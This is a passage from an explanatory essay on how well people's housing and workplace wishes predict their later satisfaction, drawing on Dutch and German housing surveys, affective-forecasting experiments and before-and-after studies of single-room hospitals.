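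People moving out would have the same effect. Those who hated their apartment most had the strongest reason to leave, and by 2008 the interviewers would have reached them in their new houses, as part of the group that gave apartments 15.8. Correcting for income and household size does not solve this, because people with the same income and household size can differ in how much they mind hearing the neighbours.

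Adaptation could also have been stronger than these figures suggest. Jansen asked about preferences at the same time as everything else, so someone who had moved into an apartment reluctantly and come to love it would have said they preferred apartments and been counted among the 59 who had what they wanted. The main analysis would also have left out anyone so content that they no longer wished to move. The remaining 20 were therefore people who had not fully adapted.

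The interaction could also arise because the scale stops at 100. Among people without an apartment, those who want one already rate it 74.9, which leaves little room for experience to raise the score, while those who do not want one rate it 15.8.

A comparison between renters and owners offers some support for adaptation. People who rented but wanted to own rated renting at 49.3, against 21.9 from owners who had no wish to rent. People who owned but wanted to rent rated owning at 29.9, against 25.8 from renters who had no wish to own. Reluctant renters often cannot afford to buy, whereas reluctant owners can usually sell. If the gap came mainly from people leaving homes they disliked, it should be larger among owners, since they can leave more easily. It was much smaller, which fits the idea that people come to accept mainly what they cannot change. But there were only 45 reluctant owners,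 and some of them may have wanted to rent because owning had taught them how much repairs cost.

Evidence from offices counts against any simple rule that people come to like what they live with. Building Use Studies reports that people who spend fewer hours in a building tend to rate it more favourably, so a large part-time staff raises the building's scores. *Productivity in Buildings* likewise notes that people who come in once or twice a week usually respond more positively than those who come in for five days. Part-timers may have different jobs or better desks, so this too is only a comparison between different people. Still, discomforts such as draughts may well become harder to bear the more days a person spends in the building.

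Jansen's figures can show only that people who have something tend to rate it higher than people who do not. To find out how much of this is adaptation, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a move and track those who move out again, much as Odermatt and Stutzer followed German home buyers from year to year.

Whatever the cause, living in an apartment did not remove the wish for something else. The reluctant residents' score of 38.2 is still on the unattractive side of the scale, closer to the 15.8 of people who had avoided apartments than to the 81.4 of people who had chosen them. The strong link between wishes and ratings should also be treated with some caution, because "Which type of home would you prefer?" and "How attractive is an apartment?" are nearly the same question, and a person who answers both in one telephone call will try to be consistent.

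A second study also gives reason for that caution. Jansen (2012), in *The Impact of Socio-Demographic Characteristics, Objective Housing Quality and Preference*, used the 2012 round of the same Dutch survey, in which interviewers asked, "Taken everything into account, how satisfied are you with your current dwelling?" The average answer was 8.2 out of 10. Among people willing to move, those whose home matched their preferences were no more satisfied than those whose home did not. People living in a detached house gave it 8.4 if they wanted one and 8.5 if they wanted something else. Jansen also counted how many of seven features of each home differed from what its occupant wanted, and the number made no detectable difference to satisfaction.

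A mismatch may lower people's opinion of the feature but barely affect their opinion of the home, which also depends on the garden, the street and years of memories. This would reconcile the two studies and fit what the forgiveness scores suggest about offices. Another possible explanation is that many mismatches are mild, such as having five rooms and wanting six. Apartments may be an exception. The 20 apartment residents who wanted to live in an apartment rated their home 7.9 on average, and the 22 who did not rated it 6.7. Jansen thought these groups too small to test, but a difference of 1.2 points is large on a scale where most people answer 7, 8 or 9.

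### Who answers, and what they compare it with

All these figures describe only the people who replied. Suppose a building has 100 occupants, half of them return the questionnaire, and 70% of those are satisfied. Then 35 people are known to be satisfied, and the true share could be anywhere from 35% to 85%, depending on the 50 who didn't reply. If 80 people reply and 70% of them are satisfied, the range narrows to between 56% and 76%. Building Use Studies prefers paper for this reason. Its paper surveys get replies from 80% or more of occupants, and its internet surveys from 50% or less. It is hard to guess whether the replies overstate or understate satisfaction, because people who hate a building may be the keenest to complain, or they may have stopped believing that anyone will listen.

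Home surveys are even harder because samples are small and some residents are hostile. Building Use Studies advises sending researchers in pairs for safety. Researchers also miss everyone who has moved out. If the family sells its house in the fourth year, a researcher who visits in the fifth will record the new owners' satisfaction score of 8 instead of the family's 6, and the house will appear to have improved.

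People also judge a building by comparing it with others, such as their present home. In Jansen's study, people whose homes had one or two rooms rated a three-room home 69.8, while people with four rooms rated it 43.9. Household size probably explains some of this difference, since larger households rated three rooms lower. The interviewers had also told respondents to take their present home and income as the starting point, which invites this comparison. But it is a natural comparison, and people may also compare their home with those of friends and relatives, which Jansen did not measure.

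In one of the Probe studies, staff judged their new building against what they had recently been used to. At the Queens Building of De Montfort University, academics who were used to private offices had moved to cramped desks in open-plan rooms. Leaman and Bordass report that 73% of the staff were dissatisfied with the noise, the highest figure of any Probe building and well above the overall figure of 42%. The rooms probably were noisy, but staff who had come from a worse open-plan office might have given them a better score.

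Feelings about an employer can also affect the ratings. Someone who is angry with a manager may rate the ventilation poorly. The BUS questionnaire has no questions about people's jobs that would reveal this, because managers have to approve the survey and, as Leaman and Bordass put it, "they are frightened of the answers". The effect can also be favourable. One Probe office ranked fifth out of fifteen for comfort but first of the eight buildings that had a satisfaction score. Leaman and Bordass think this may partly reflect its management, which had involved staff in decisions about the building and held meetings before the move to explain how it would work.

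Dutch researchers ask people about their jobs in a questionnaire called WODI Light. *Post-Occupancy Evaluation of Facilities Change* (van der Voordt, de Been and Maarleveld, 2012) describes an analysis of 2,197 people in 17 offices who had completed a longer version. People's estimates of how much of their working time was productive depended more on their satisfaction with their job than on their satisfaction with the office. Satisfaction with the office mattered considerably more when they rated how well the office supported people's productivity. This suggests that answers to questions about the building are less affected by people's feelings about work, although part of the link between the two office ratings must come from asking the same person for both.

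Landlords may have a similar influence on ratings of homes. In the 2012 Dutch survey, tenants' satisfaction was about 0.7 points lower than owners', even after Jansen allowed for age, household size, dwelling type, neighbourhood, outdoor space and the home's rent or price. Bad landlords could explain the gap, but so could rules against repainting the kitchen, or poor maintenance that those measures missed.

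The date of a survey matters because in the first months people may be pleased by the novelty or annoyed by equipment that does not work yet. Van der Voordt and colleagues describe an evaluation only four months after a move, in which one group of staff liked the look of their new office better than the old one but were less happy with the storage and the computer systems. Either reaction might have faded by the following year. According to Usable Buildings, the Probe team waited until the buildings it studied had settled down.

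The season in which people are surveyed can also affect their answers. The BUS form asks about both summer and winter, so anyone who fills it in is answering at least partly from memory. If the results of Kahneman and colleagues' cold-water experiment apply here, people asked in March about last summer will remember the worst afternoon better than the average one. Someone who moved in after the summer has no summer in the building to remember. Building Use Studies mentions the possibility of surveying a group of new houses after six months and again after eighteen. By the second survey, every household would have lived there through at least one summer and one winter. Because both surveys would fall in the same season, the researchers would also be less likely to mistake an effect of the weather for a change in residents' opinions.

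## How well housing wishes predict later satisfaction

Two surveys after a move can show how satisfaction changes, but researchers also have to ask people before the move to learn what they expected. Even then, the results can mislead if people chose their own homes, as Jansen's respondents did. Assigning homes by lottery removes this problem.

### The dormitory lottery

In 2003, Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert published a study of college students who were assigned to dormitories at random. According to Wilson and Gilbert's summary in *Affective Forecasting* (2005), the students predicted how happy they would be overall a year later, on a scale from 1 (unhappy) to 7 (happy), if they were assigned to a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. They expected the assignment to matter a great deal, but a year later the students in desirable and undesirable dormitories were almost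 equally happy.

The students were too hopeful about the good dormitories and too gloomy about the bad ones, so general optimism can't explain their errors. Wilson and Gilbert call this pattern the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long one will react to an event. People are much better at predicting whether they will like something. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), a review of this research, found no notable errors in those predictions.

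Wilson and Gilbert propose focalism as one cause. People who imagine an event think about little else and forget how much other things will occupy their attention. A student picturing the worst dormitory doesn't picture the exams, friendships and colds that will fill the same year. Football fans make a similar mistake when they predict how they will feel after a big game. Their predictions became more moderate when researchers first had them think about what else they would be doing that week. An architect could try the same with a family by asking them to describe an ordinary Tuesday in the new house.

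In their second experiment, Dunn and colleagues found a more specific cause, the isolation effect, in which people comparing options ignore whatever the options have in common. Every dormitory comes with neighbours and people to eat with, so students comparing dormitories think about location and room size. As Odermatt and Stutzer describe the study, students gave physical features far more weight than social ones when they predicted their happiness, although the social features turned out to matter more.

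Dunn has since given home buyers similar advice in UBC News' *The psychology of buying and selling a house* (2016), where she warns that they easily get caught up in comparing physical features and should consider how each place will affect their relationships. A design brief can make relationships harder to consider because its schedule of rooms and spaces doesn't include them.

### When the wrong weights pick the wrong home

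The students' mistake can be written as a difference between two sets of weights. Give each home h a score xᵢ(h) for each feature i. The satisfaction that people expect from the home, and the satisfaction they later report, are then

expected(h) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ(h) and lived(h) = Σ vᵢ xᵢ(h),

where w is the weight a feature gets in the wish and v is the weight it has in daily life. The forecasting error for a home is Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ) xᵢ(h).

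Suppose the family is choosing between the detached house and a terraced house near its old flat. It accurately scores both from 0 to 10 on physical features and on the social life they allow. In its wish, physical features have a weight of 0.7 and social life 0.3. In daily life, these weights are reversed.

| | Detached house | Terraced house |
|---|---|---|
| Physical features | 9 | 6 |
| Social life | 5 | 7 |
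| Expected satisfaction | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.8 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.3 |
| Lived satisfaction | 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.2 | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.7 |

The family picks the detached house, expecting it to be 1.5 points better, but would have been half a point happier in the terraced house.

A wrong weight doesn't always lead to the wrong choice. The detached house is 3 points better on physical features and 2 points worse on social life. If p is the weight on physical features and 1 − p the weight on social life, the detached house scores higher when 3p > 2(1 − p), or p > 0.4. The ranking reverses only if the weight in the wish and the weight in daily life fall on opposite sides of 0.4. If the weight on physical features in daily life were 0.5, the family would rate the detached house 7.0 and the terrace 6.5. The detached house would still be the right choice, although the family would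 be disappointed because it had expected 7.8.

Ignoring a feature that two homes share doesn't change which one a family should choose. If both houses scored 6 for social life, the detached one would still score higher under any weights that gave physical features some importance. The family would only overestimate the difference, expecting a gap of 2.1 points and finding one of 0.9. The same may have been true of the students, if social life was much the same in every dormitory. But social life would differ between the homes for a family leaving the city, because its friends will stay behind.

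In practice, v is hard to find. An architect can ask earlier clients how satisfied they are and see which features go with high scores, but those clients chose their own houses, and the result is an average that may not fit this family's tastes.

### Side by side, or in July

Comparing homes can also distort wishes through what Christopher Hsee and Jiao Zhang call distinction bias. People who compare options directly overestimate how much the differences will matter once they live with just one. Side by side, a living room of 40 square metres looks clearly better than one of 34, but a family living with the smaller room would find it hard to notice the missing six square metres without the larger one for comparison. This bias works alongside the isolation effect, which makes people neglect what the options share. Distinction bias should be weakest for differences that people notice every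 day without any comparison, such as having no bedroom for the grandmother.

Buyers also compare a new home with their previous one. Odermatt and Stutzer cite research by Uri Simonsohn and George Loewenstein, who found that households moving from an expensive city to a cheaper one spend more on housing there because the prices look low to them. Simonsohn and Loewenstein took this as evidence that people are unsure how much they want to spend on housing and look for cues.

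Projection bias is the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present tastes. In *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, Busse, Pope and colleagues looked for this bias in more than four million house sales. A swimming pool and central air conditioning each added more to a home's value when the buyer signed the contract in summer than in winter. For a pool, the difference was $1,600, according to *Weather matters when buying a home or car* (2012).

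Some of that difference could be sensible, since a buyer who signs in June can swim within weeks, while one who signs in November has to wait. People who care most about pools may also house-hunt in summer. Sales of black vehicles fell by 5.6% when the weather changed from overcast to clear, which is harder to justify because one day's weather is almost no guide to the years in which someone will drive the car. The abstract of the journal version, *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (Busse, Pope and colleagues, 2015), covered only cars, so the housing result deserves less confidence. The housing result is still a reason to be careful with a brief written during a heatwave, when a family may focus on shade and say little about heating.

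### What "How happy will you be?" means

The dormitory study asked students about their overall happiness, which may have misled the researchers. Suppose a student imagines being assigned to the worst dormitory and predicts a happiness of 3, by which she means how she will feel about the dormitory. A year later, a researcher asks how happy she is without mentioning where she lives. She answers 5 because she has made good friends and passed her exams. The researcher records an error of two points, but she may dislike the dormitory exactly as much as she expected.

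Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, tested this objection with the 2008 American presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, students who supported Barack Obama or John McCain predicted how happy they would be if Obama won, on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers asked half the students how happy they would be "in general" and the other half how happy they would be about Obama's election. The wording made almost no difference. Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 in general and 7.50 about the result, and McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06.

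After the election, students who were asked how happy they were in general gave less extreme answers than either group of supporters had predicted. When asked how happy they were about the result, McCain's supporters felt about as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than predicted. Individual predictions also matched later feelings about the result much more closely than later feelings in general, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.30.

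Levine and colleagues then asked other students how they had understood the general question. At least three-quarters said they had taken it to mean their feelings about the result. In a further study, students predicted how happy they would be in general after a disappointing exam grade. Those who got a disappointing grade had predicted 4.4 on average and reported 6.4. Another group first answered a question about the grade itself and one about whether it would affect their overall mood, which made it clearer what "in general" meant. Their average error was 0.6 points instead of 1.9, or about two-thirds smaller.

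Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). Much of their criticism concerns Levine and colleagues' meta-analysis of 84 earlier studies. Wilson and Gilbert objected that it left out studies that contradicted its claim, misclassified others, and included experiments designed to reduce the bias.

These choices affect whether people appear to misjudge their feelings about an event itself. When studies asked about those feelings immediately after the event, Levine and colleagues found no overestimation on average (−0.01 standard deviations), while Wilson and Gilbert's recalculation gave 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies. When studies asked after a delay, their estimates were 0.37 and 0.53, respectively. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, answered that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded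 only selected studies, without stating a rule they applied to all of them. They also showed that people overestimated most, by either side's figures, when a study asked about feelings in general after a delay.

Levine and colleagues disagree with Wilson and Gilbert partly about what counts as a delay. Levine and colleagues had people predict how bad they would feel after reading an article about a child's death, and the average prediction was 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Other people read the article and rated their feelings immediately afterwards, averaging 4.33, which is not reliably different from the prediction. A third group watched a neutral video for two minutes before answering and averaged 2.93. Wilson and Gilbert would say that people are still thinking about the article two minutes later, so the prediction was wrong. Levine and colleagues think the video had already drawn their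 attention elsewhere.

Both sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will change their general wellbeing, and for housing this agreement may matter more than the dispute. People spend most of their years in a house thinking about something else. But the students' gloomy predictions about bad dormitories may have been correct about how they would feel about the dormitories themselves. Designers therefore have reason to hesitate before citing the study as proof that people don't know which buildings they like.

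### German home buyers before and after the purchase

The German survey that Odermatt and Stutzer used largely avoids this ambiguity. Each year it asks people to rate from 0 to 10 how satisfied they are with their life, "all things considered", and in many years it then asks them to rate on the same scale how they think they will feel in five years. Neither question mentions a house, so the survey doesn't prompt buyers to imagine their new home and then ask them about something else.

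Odermatt and Stutzer measured how far each buyer's two answers rose above that same buyer's answers from four or more years before the purchase. They corrected for age, region, the year of the survey and other circumstances, and used tenants who never bought to help estimate the general trends. If Pⱼ is the rise in predicted satisfaction at time j, and Lⱼ₊₅ is the rise in actual satisfaction five years later, then

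forecasting error = Pⱼ − Lⱼ₊₅.

The subtraction removes habitual optimism, because someone who always expects too much of the future also does so before buying a house. The main results are for the 839 buyers who moved from a rented home and gave the purchase as their only main reason for moving.

| Time of the prediction | Predicted rise | Actual rise about five years later | Forecasting error |
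|---|---|---|---|
| Last four months before the move | 0.359 | 0.105 | 0.254 |
| First four months after the move | 0.443 | 0.141 | 0.302 |
| Five to twelve months after the move | 0.342 | 0.141 | 0.201 |

Buyers' life satisfaction was 0.415 points above its earlier level in the first four months in the new home, and still 0.141 above it after five to six years. But the lasting gain was only about a third of what they had predicted, and it is uncertain. An estimate of 0.105 is too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.141 is significant only by a lenient test. Among people who had owned for six years or more, the gain was 0.179 and statistically clearer, so it probably does last.

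Satisfaction was already up 0.327 points in the last months before the move, so not all of the early rise came from living in the house. Buyers may have been looking forward to the move, or whatever let them afford a house may also have improved their lives. The prediction error of 0.254 points is modest on an eleven-point scale, but it is more than a third of the difference in people's life satisfaction between when they are in work and when they are out of work. With a standard error of about 0.1, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.05 to 0.45.

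The error depended on what people were buying and why. When Odermatt and Stutzer left out the 228 people who had bought apartments, the error before the move rose to 0.375. In a broader sample of 2,136 new owners, which included people who had moved for a job or marriage and people who had not moved, the errors were smaller and statistically clear only after the purchase. People who bought the home they were already living in, and so knew its neighbours and faults, showed neither a gain nor an error, though this sample was small.

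Moving itself seems to cause some of the error. Tenants who moved to another rented home predicted accurately before the move, but in the year after it they overestimated their later satisfaction by 0.10 to 0.15 points, about half the error of the main group of buyers. When Odermatt and Stutzer compared these tenants with home buyers who had moved for any reason, the difference was no longer significant. The largest errors therefore seem to occur among people who moved in order to own a home.

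People who had moved because of faults in their old home, such as too little space or too high a rent, made considerably larger errors in predicting their later satisfaction, especially just before moving. Odermatt and Stutzer suggest that these movers foresaw the relief but not how soon they would get used to it. This matters for design briefs because many wishes start as complaints about the present home.

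The clearest division was between buyers with different goals in life. From survey answers, Odermatt and Stutzer classed buyers as extrinsically oriented if they gave relatively high importance to income, success at work and being able to buy things, and as intrinsically oriented if they cared relatively more about family, friends and helping others. Just before the move, the extrinsically oriented buyers expected a rise of 0.522 points, but they gained 0.031. The intrinsically oriented buyers expected 0.191 and gained 0.237. The difference between the two groups' forecasting errors (0.491 and −0.046) is statistically significant, but the difference between their gains is not statistically significant.

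On this evidence, the father who wanted a yard to show his friends how well the family had done was more likely to be disappointed than the mother who wanted to watch the children play. But the goals were not randomly assigned, and the two groups also differed in age, sex and work. The average error can also be near zero when some people expected too much and others expected too little.

Odermatt and Stutzer treat the contrast as evidence that some buyers are wrong about what they like. Misjudging the burden of a loan may explain some of the error too. The two cite a survey of 117 home owners by Erik Hoelzl and colleagues, who found that people wrongly expected their loan to feel like less of a burden over time. People can overestimate how much they will get used to something, as well as underestimate it.

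Odermatt and Stutzer found that the errors did not last. In predictions that buyers made one to three years after the purchase, the average error was only about 0.05 points, indistinguishable from zero. An architect who wants to know what a detached house is like to live in would do better to ask a family in its second or third year there than one that has just moved in.

### More space

British data suggest that people who wish for a bigger home can gain lasting satisfaction from getting one, because they don't fully adapt to it. *The relationship between size of living space and subjective well-being* uses the British Household Panel Survey, which interviewed the same households every year. People who moved to get a larger home became more satisfied with their housing in the year of the move. Their satisfaction then fell a little and levelled out.

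An increase in rooms per person raised men's and women's satisfaction with their housing by similar amounts, but it had only a weak effect on life satisfaction and mental health, and only for men. The paper suggests that status explains this difference between men and women, assuming that men's standing depends more on wealth and that a large home displays it. The German buyers who cared about success do not clearly support this explanation, because they gained so little. Men and women may also use extra rooms differently or share the cleaning unequally, which would explain the difference without status.

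What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Housing and wellbeing* (2024) analysed the English Housing Survey from 2013 to 2020 and also found no strong correlation between wellbeing and type of dwelling. The analysis compared different households, many of which had chosen the type of home they wanted, so it doesn't show that a family would be equally happy in any type.

A family that wants more space is therefore probably right that it will prefer the larger house and keep preferring it, but is more likely to be wrong if it expects the space to make life much better. Levine and colleagues drew the same distinction between feelings about an event and feelings in general. An architect can ask both which house a client would prefer and whether they expect to be happier in it, because a client may want a good house for its own sake, or for someone else's, without expecting it to make them happier.

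### Choices that people cannot undo

Clients often ask for designs they can change later, with movable walls or a study that could become a bedroom. People like to keep their options open, but doing so may make them less satisfied with what they choose. Gilbert and Ebert studied this with photographs and posters in *Decisions and Revisions* (2002).

Harvard students learned to use a darkroom, and each printed two photographs that meant something to them. The experimenter then asked them to give one up, telling some that they could swap the prints during the next few days and others that the rejected print was leaving for England straight away. Thirty students predicted how much they would like the print they had kept, and expected the chance to swap to make no difference. Twenty-five others reported their feelings a few days later. Among these, the students who could not swap had grown fonder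 of the print they kept, relative to the one they gave up, than the students who could. Only one person had asked to swap.

The students in that experiment knew the rules before they chose, so those with no second chance may have chosen more carefully. In a second experiment, 60 students ranked nine art posters and chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. The experimenter told them only afterwards whether the choice was final or they could exchange the poster within a month. Fifteen minutes later, students with a final choice ranked their poster higher than before, and those who could exchange it did not. Students asked to predict their ranking did not expect this change. When Gilbert and Ebert described the experiment to 89 other students, 66% said they would rather be in the group that could exchange the poster, the group that ended up less satisfied.

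Gilbert and Ebert explain this with what they call the psychological immune system, the habits of mind that lead people to see their situation in a better light. These habits have the strongest effect when people can't change the situation. For example, someone who can't return a tiny sports car enjoys feeling like an astronaut in it, while someone who can still return it keeps noticing how cramped it is. People don't notice these habits, so they don't allow for them when they predict how they will feel.

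The evidence is thin, since only 25 and 29 people reported their actual liking in the two experiments, and the main results only just passed the usual statistical test. The experiments also involved posters, which are very different from houses. The explanation fits Jansen's reluctant tenants, who rated renting less harshly than owners did and often could not stop renting. It fits less well with the German tenants who bought the home they already lived in. Buying made their situation much harder to reverse while the rooms and neighbours stayed the same, but their life satisfaction did not measurably rise. The survey question was about life as a whole, so they may still have become fonder of the home.

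Gilbert and Ebert say that being able to change one's mind can be worthwhile when people know little about their options and might make a dreadful mistake, and they give choosing a place to live as an example. A family that has lived only in city flats is in roughly that position. It could rent a detached house for a year before commissioning one. The family might like the rented house a little less because it knows it can leave, but by the end of the year it would know what the drive to work is like in winter and whether anybody uses the yard.

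## Hospitals and offices studied before and after a move

When hospitals in England, Australia and the Netherlands replaced shared wards with single rooms, researchers recorded people's views before and after the move. In England and Australia, they also recorded what nurses expected. Nurses can't try out a new hospital before it is built, as a family can rent a detached house before commissioning one, and somebody else usually decides what the hospital will be like. None of the people studied chose the new building as home buyers choose a house, so self-selection is less of a problem than in the housing studies. However, some nurses may have left because of the new rooms, and the researchers mostly questioned different people before and after the move.

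### Tunbridge Wells

Tunbridge Wells Hospital opened in 2011 as the first hospital in England's National Health Service (NHS) with only single rooms on every ward. It replaced two older sites, where most patients lay in large bays or in Nightingale wards, long open rooms with beds along the sides. In *One size fits all?*, Maben, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) studied four wards for new admissions, surgical patients, older people and new mothers. They surveyed 55 staff before the move and 55 at least a year after it. Some of the average staff ratings follow, with higher scores for more favourable opinions.

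| What staff rated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patient privacy and confidentiality | 2.54 | 4.31 |
| Support for infection control | 2.75 | 4.25 |
| Interaction with family and visitors | 2.74 | 3.90 |
| Patient safety | 3.23 | 3.32 |
| Ability to deliver high-quality care | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| Teamwork and training | 3.55 | 2.96 |

All these changes except the one in patient safety are statistically significant. Pedometer readings also showed that staff walked further. Maben and colleagues put the increase at 17%, from 716 to 839 steps an hour, after adjusting for ward, job and day of the week and leaving out the maternity ward.

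Single rooms can't account for all the gains. Some of the old buildings were about a hundred years old, and a modern hospital with shared bays would also have been cleaner and more spacious. The move to a new building is less likely to explain the lower scores for teamwork and quality of care, because it should have made staff rate things more favourably in general.

Staff ratings for infection control rose by 1.5 points, but Maben and colleagues found no evidence that single rooms reduced infections. Infection specialists at the hospital worried that the rooms made colleagues complacent about basic precautions. Staff can see that a door is closed but not whether bacteria are spreading, so their ratings are poor evidence of infection rates.

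Working in single rooms did little to change what staff wanted. The most common preference was an equal mix of single rooms and bays, both before the move (38%) and after it (40%). Only 18% wanted single rooms throughout after the move. The share who wanted most beds in bays fell from 36% to 22%. Some staff may have come to like single rooms more, but with 55 people in each group, the drop could be due to chance.

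### Which forecasts came true

In *Nursing work and sensory experiences of hospital design*, Donetto, Penfold and colleagues (2017) reanalysed 25 interviews with nurses and healthcare assistants from two of the Tunbridge Wells wards. In the 12 interviews from before the move, staff were worried about the new rooms. One person on the admissions ward said that staff could see who was shouting and decide whom to help first, and expected to lose that ability after the move. Another, on the surgical ward, said that colleagues might not hear a call for help from a side room.

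Cusack, Munt and colleagues questioned nurses and patients at an Adelaide hospital in 2016, when it still had shared rooms. Between 2019 and 2021, they questioned other nurses and patients in the new building (*Comparison of experiences of nursing staff and patients before and after move*, 2023).

Planners also expected benefits from the Tunbridge Wells design. Donetto and colleagues report that England's National Patient Safety Agency promoted it as a way to reduce infections, falls and length of stay. According to King's College London's *Researcher comments on first single room hospital in England*, the hospital assumed in its business plan that nurses would have more time at the bedside because drugs and equipment would be in one place.

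| Expected effect of single rooms | Who expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| More privacy for patients | Nurses and patients in Adelaide | Both groups reported more privacy |
| Patients harder to see | Nurses in both hospitals | Nurses in both hospitals reported this |
| Harder to get a colleague's help | Nurses in Tunbridge Wells | Nurses reported this |
| More falls | Nurses in both hospitals | No lasting rise clearly due to the rooms in Tunbridge Wells; no rates available for Adelaide |
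| Fewer infections | The safety agency; nurses in Adelaide | No evidence of a reduction in Tunbridge Wells; no rates available for Adelaide |
| More time at the bedside | The Tunbridge Wells business plan | No statistically significant change |

The safety agency and the nurses made opposite forecasts about falls, and the evidence clearly supports neither. On the Tunbridge Wells admissions ward, falls rose from 2.3 to 13.9 per 1,000 patient-days in the first nine months after the move, then dropped to 0.7. On the ward for older people, falls remained high, but patients' stays had become about half as long, which suggests that the ward was treating different kinds of patients. Maben and colleagues found no similar jump at a second hospital, which had moved to a new building with more single rooms but some shared ones. They attribute the temporary rise mainly to the disruption of moving.

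Nurses predicted well when they could reason from what they already knew. They had looked after people in side rooms, just as the families in Iquique knew what they could spend on gas. They were also predicting particular features of their work, which is much easier than predicting overall happiness, as the students in the dormitory study had to do.

They were less successful with effects that depended on design details. At Tunbridge Wells, the designers put each bathroom on the corridor side of the room so that patients could look out over a wooded valley. The bathrooms stuck out into the corridor, and from most of it nurses could see into only one room at a time. *Evaluating a major innovation in hospital design* (2015), the full report by Maben, Griffiths and colleagues, notes that staff had not expected visibility to be so bad. The designers could have discovered this in advance by asking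 a nurse to trace a night shift on the floor plan. In RCNi's *Nurses need support in switch to single room patient accommodation*, Maben recalls that people in planning meetings spent a lot of time discussing the size of the waste bins, while nobody helped nurses think about how they would work.

Most of the other surprises were social. Nurses at Tunbridge Wells told Donetto and colleagues that they could no longer overhear another nurse handling a patient well and copy the approach. Patients who saw fewer people kept nurses talking for longer. Some nurses felt that patients had become more demanding, because patients in single rooms can't see how busy the rest of the ward is.

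In Adelaide, nurses in the new building felt cut off from one another. Cusack and colleagues write that nurses had not mentioned this in 2016 but had worried about how the move would affect teamwork. These statements can both be true if nurses foresaw difficulty in getting help but not how much they would miss each other's company. They did foresee that older patients might be lonely. The isolation effect could explain why they overlooked their own loneliness. Every ward they had worked on had colleagues within earshot, so they may have taken company for granted when they compared the two buildings.

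The Adelaide evidence for such a blind spot is weak, however. The average rating for teamwork did not change, and only 14% of the nurses invited to the second survey completed it. Nurses may also have thought of isolation in 2016 without mentioning it. Some of the isolation came from the loss of the tearoom on each ward, since the new staff room was a long walk away. A hospital with single rooms could still have a tearoom on every ward.

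### Did nurses get used to it?

A university hospital in Rotterdam moved to single rooms in May 2018. *Nurses' perceptions of the transition to 100% single-occupancy patient rooms* (Pruijsten, Ista and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of staff, mostly nurses and student nurses, from the winter before the move, the winter after it and 2020. In the old building, 65% agreed that the layout helped them get assistance from colleagues. This fell to 27% in the first survey after the move and rose to 47% in the second. Opinions of walking distances and access to supplies also improved between the two later surveys.

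Pruijsten and colleagues think adaptation may partly explain why the nurses gave higher ratings in 2020 than in 2018. But the hospital had also divided wards into smaller teams so that nurses had less far to walk. To that extent, their workplace had improved, and the higher ratings reflected that.

Staff turnover could have had the same effect without anyone changing their mind. If half of the 2020 respondents had never worked in the old building, and 67% of them found the layout helpful compared with 27% of the longer-serving staff, the average would be 47%. Of the 648 people who gave their names in any of the surveys, only 86 answered more than once. The pandemic further complicates the comparison, because by 2020 the hospital had moved some wards into a building with a traditional layout.

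Ratings of how well the layout helped staff monitor patients did not recover. In 2020, fewer than half of the respondents thought it helped them do this, and most patients' doors had no windows. Falls were no more common than before, with 1.39 per 1,000 patient-days in the old building and 1.38 in the new one. The share of respondents who thought the layout helped limit the risk of falls was slightly higher in the new building (45% in 2020) than in the old one (39%).

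### What patients gained and missed

Patients at a Rotterdam hospital liked the new building much better than the old one. Pruijsten, de Groot-de Schepper and colleagues (2025), in *Patients' Experiences of the Transition to a 100% Single-Occupancy Patient Room Hospital*, questioned 227 patients in the old building and 416 in the new one. Ratings of privacy, bathrooms and rooms all rose, and the share of patients bothered by noise at night fell from 44% to 12%.

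Contact with other patients was the main exception. In the old building, 76% thought it was feasible to interact with other patients, compared with 53% in the new one. In the new building, 23.5% of patients said they sometimes missed having a fellow patient to talk to. Nobody knows how much of this was due to the single rooms, because the researchers did not ask that question in the old building, where 29% of patients also had single rooms.

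Patients can miss company and still prefer a single room. At Tunbridge Wells, about two-thirds of the 32 patients interviewed after the move preferred single rooms, although 11 named the lack of contact with others as a main disadvantage. Greater privacy and a private bathroom presumably mattered more to many of them. An architect who heard only the complaint might bring back shared rooms, which most patients did not want.

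The planners in Rotterdam had expected patients to meet each other and their visitors in lounges. In the survey, 87% of patients rated the day room and seating areas as pleasant. That rating alone would have suggested that the lounges were a success, but hardly anyone used them. Patients at Tunbridge Wells rarely used their day rooms either. Some did not know where the day rooms were or whether they were allowed to leave their own rooms.

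In Rotterdam, nurses sometimes took over the patients' coffee areas for their own breaks. The nurses' rest areas were too far away, too small, or also used as meeting rooms. Infection rules also discouraged them from eating and drinking near patients. Their need for a nearby place to rest conflicted with the plan to draw patients out of their rooms.

Patients may also get the feature they asked for without the benefit they wanted from it. Most people who ask for a quiet hospital room want to sleep. Far fewer patients in Rotterdam complained about noise, but Pruijsten and colleagues report that another study at the hospital found that patients slept only slightly better. Pain and early-morning visits from staff can still wake a patient in a quiet room.

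### When patients and nurses disagree

At Tunbridge Wells, two-thirds of patients preferred single rooms, while one-fifth, including almost half of the men, preferred to share. Among staff, 18% wanted a hospital with only single rooms. The two groups disagreed less than these figures suggest, because patients were thinking about which room they would like for themselves and staff about how to divide up a whole ward.

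On a ward of 30 patients with the same preferences, 20 would want a single room, 6 would want to share and 4 would have no clear preference. A ward with 24 single rooms and a six-bed bay could satisfy them all and give staff some of the mix they wanted. An equal mix, which staff chose most often, would leave five patients without the single room they preferred. These figures ignore infections and the need to separate men from women, which make bays harder to fill. Pruijsten and colleagues cite a calculation that 85 single rooms can replace 100 beds in shared rooms, because any patient can go into any free room.

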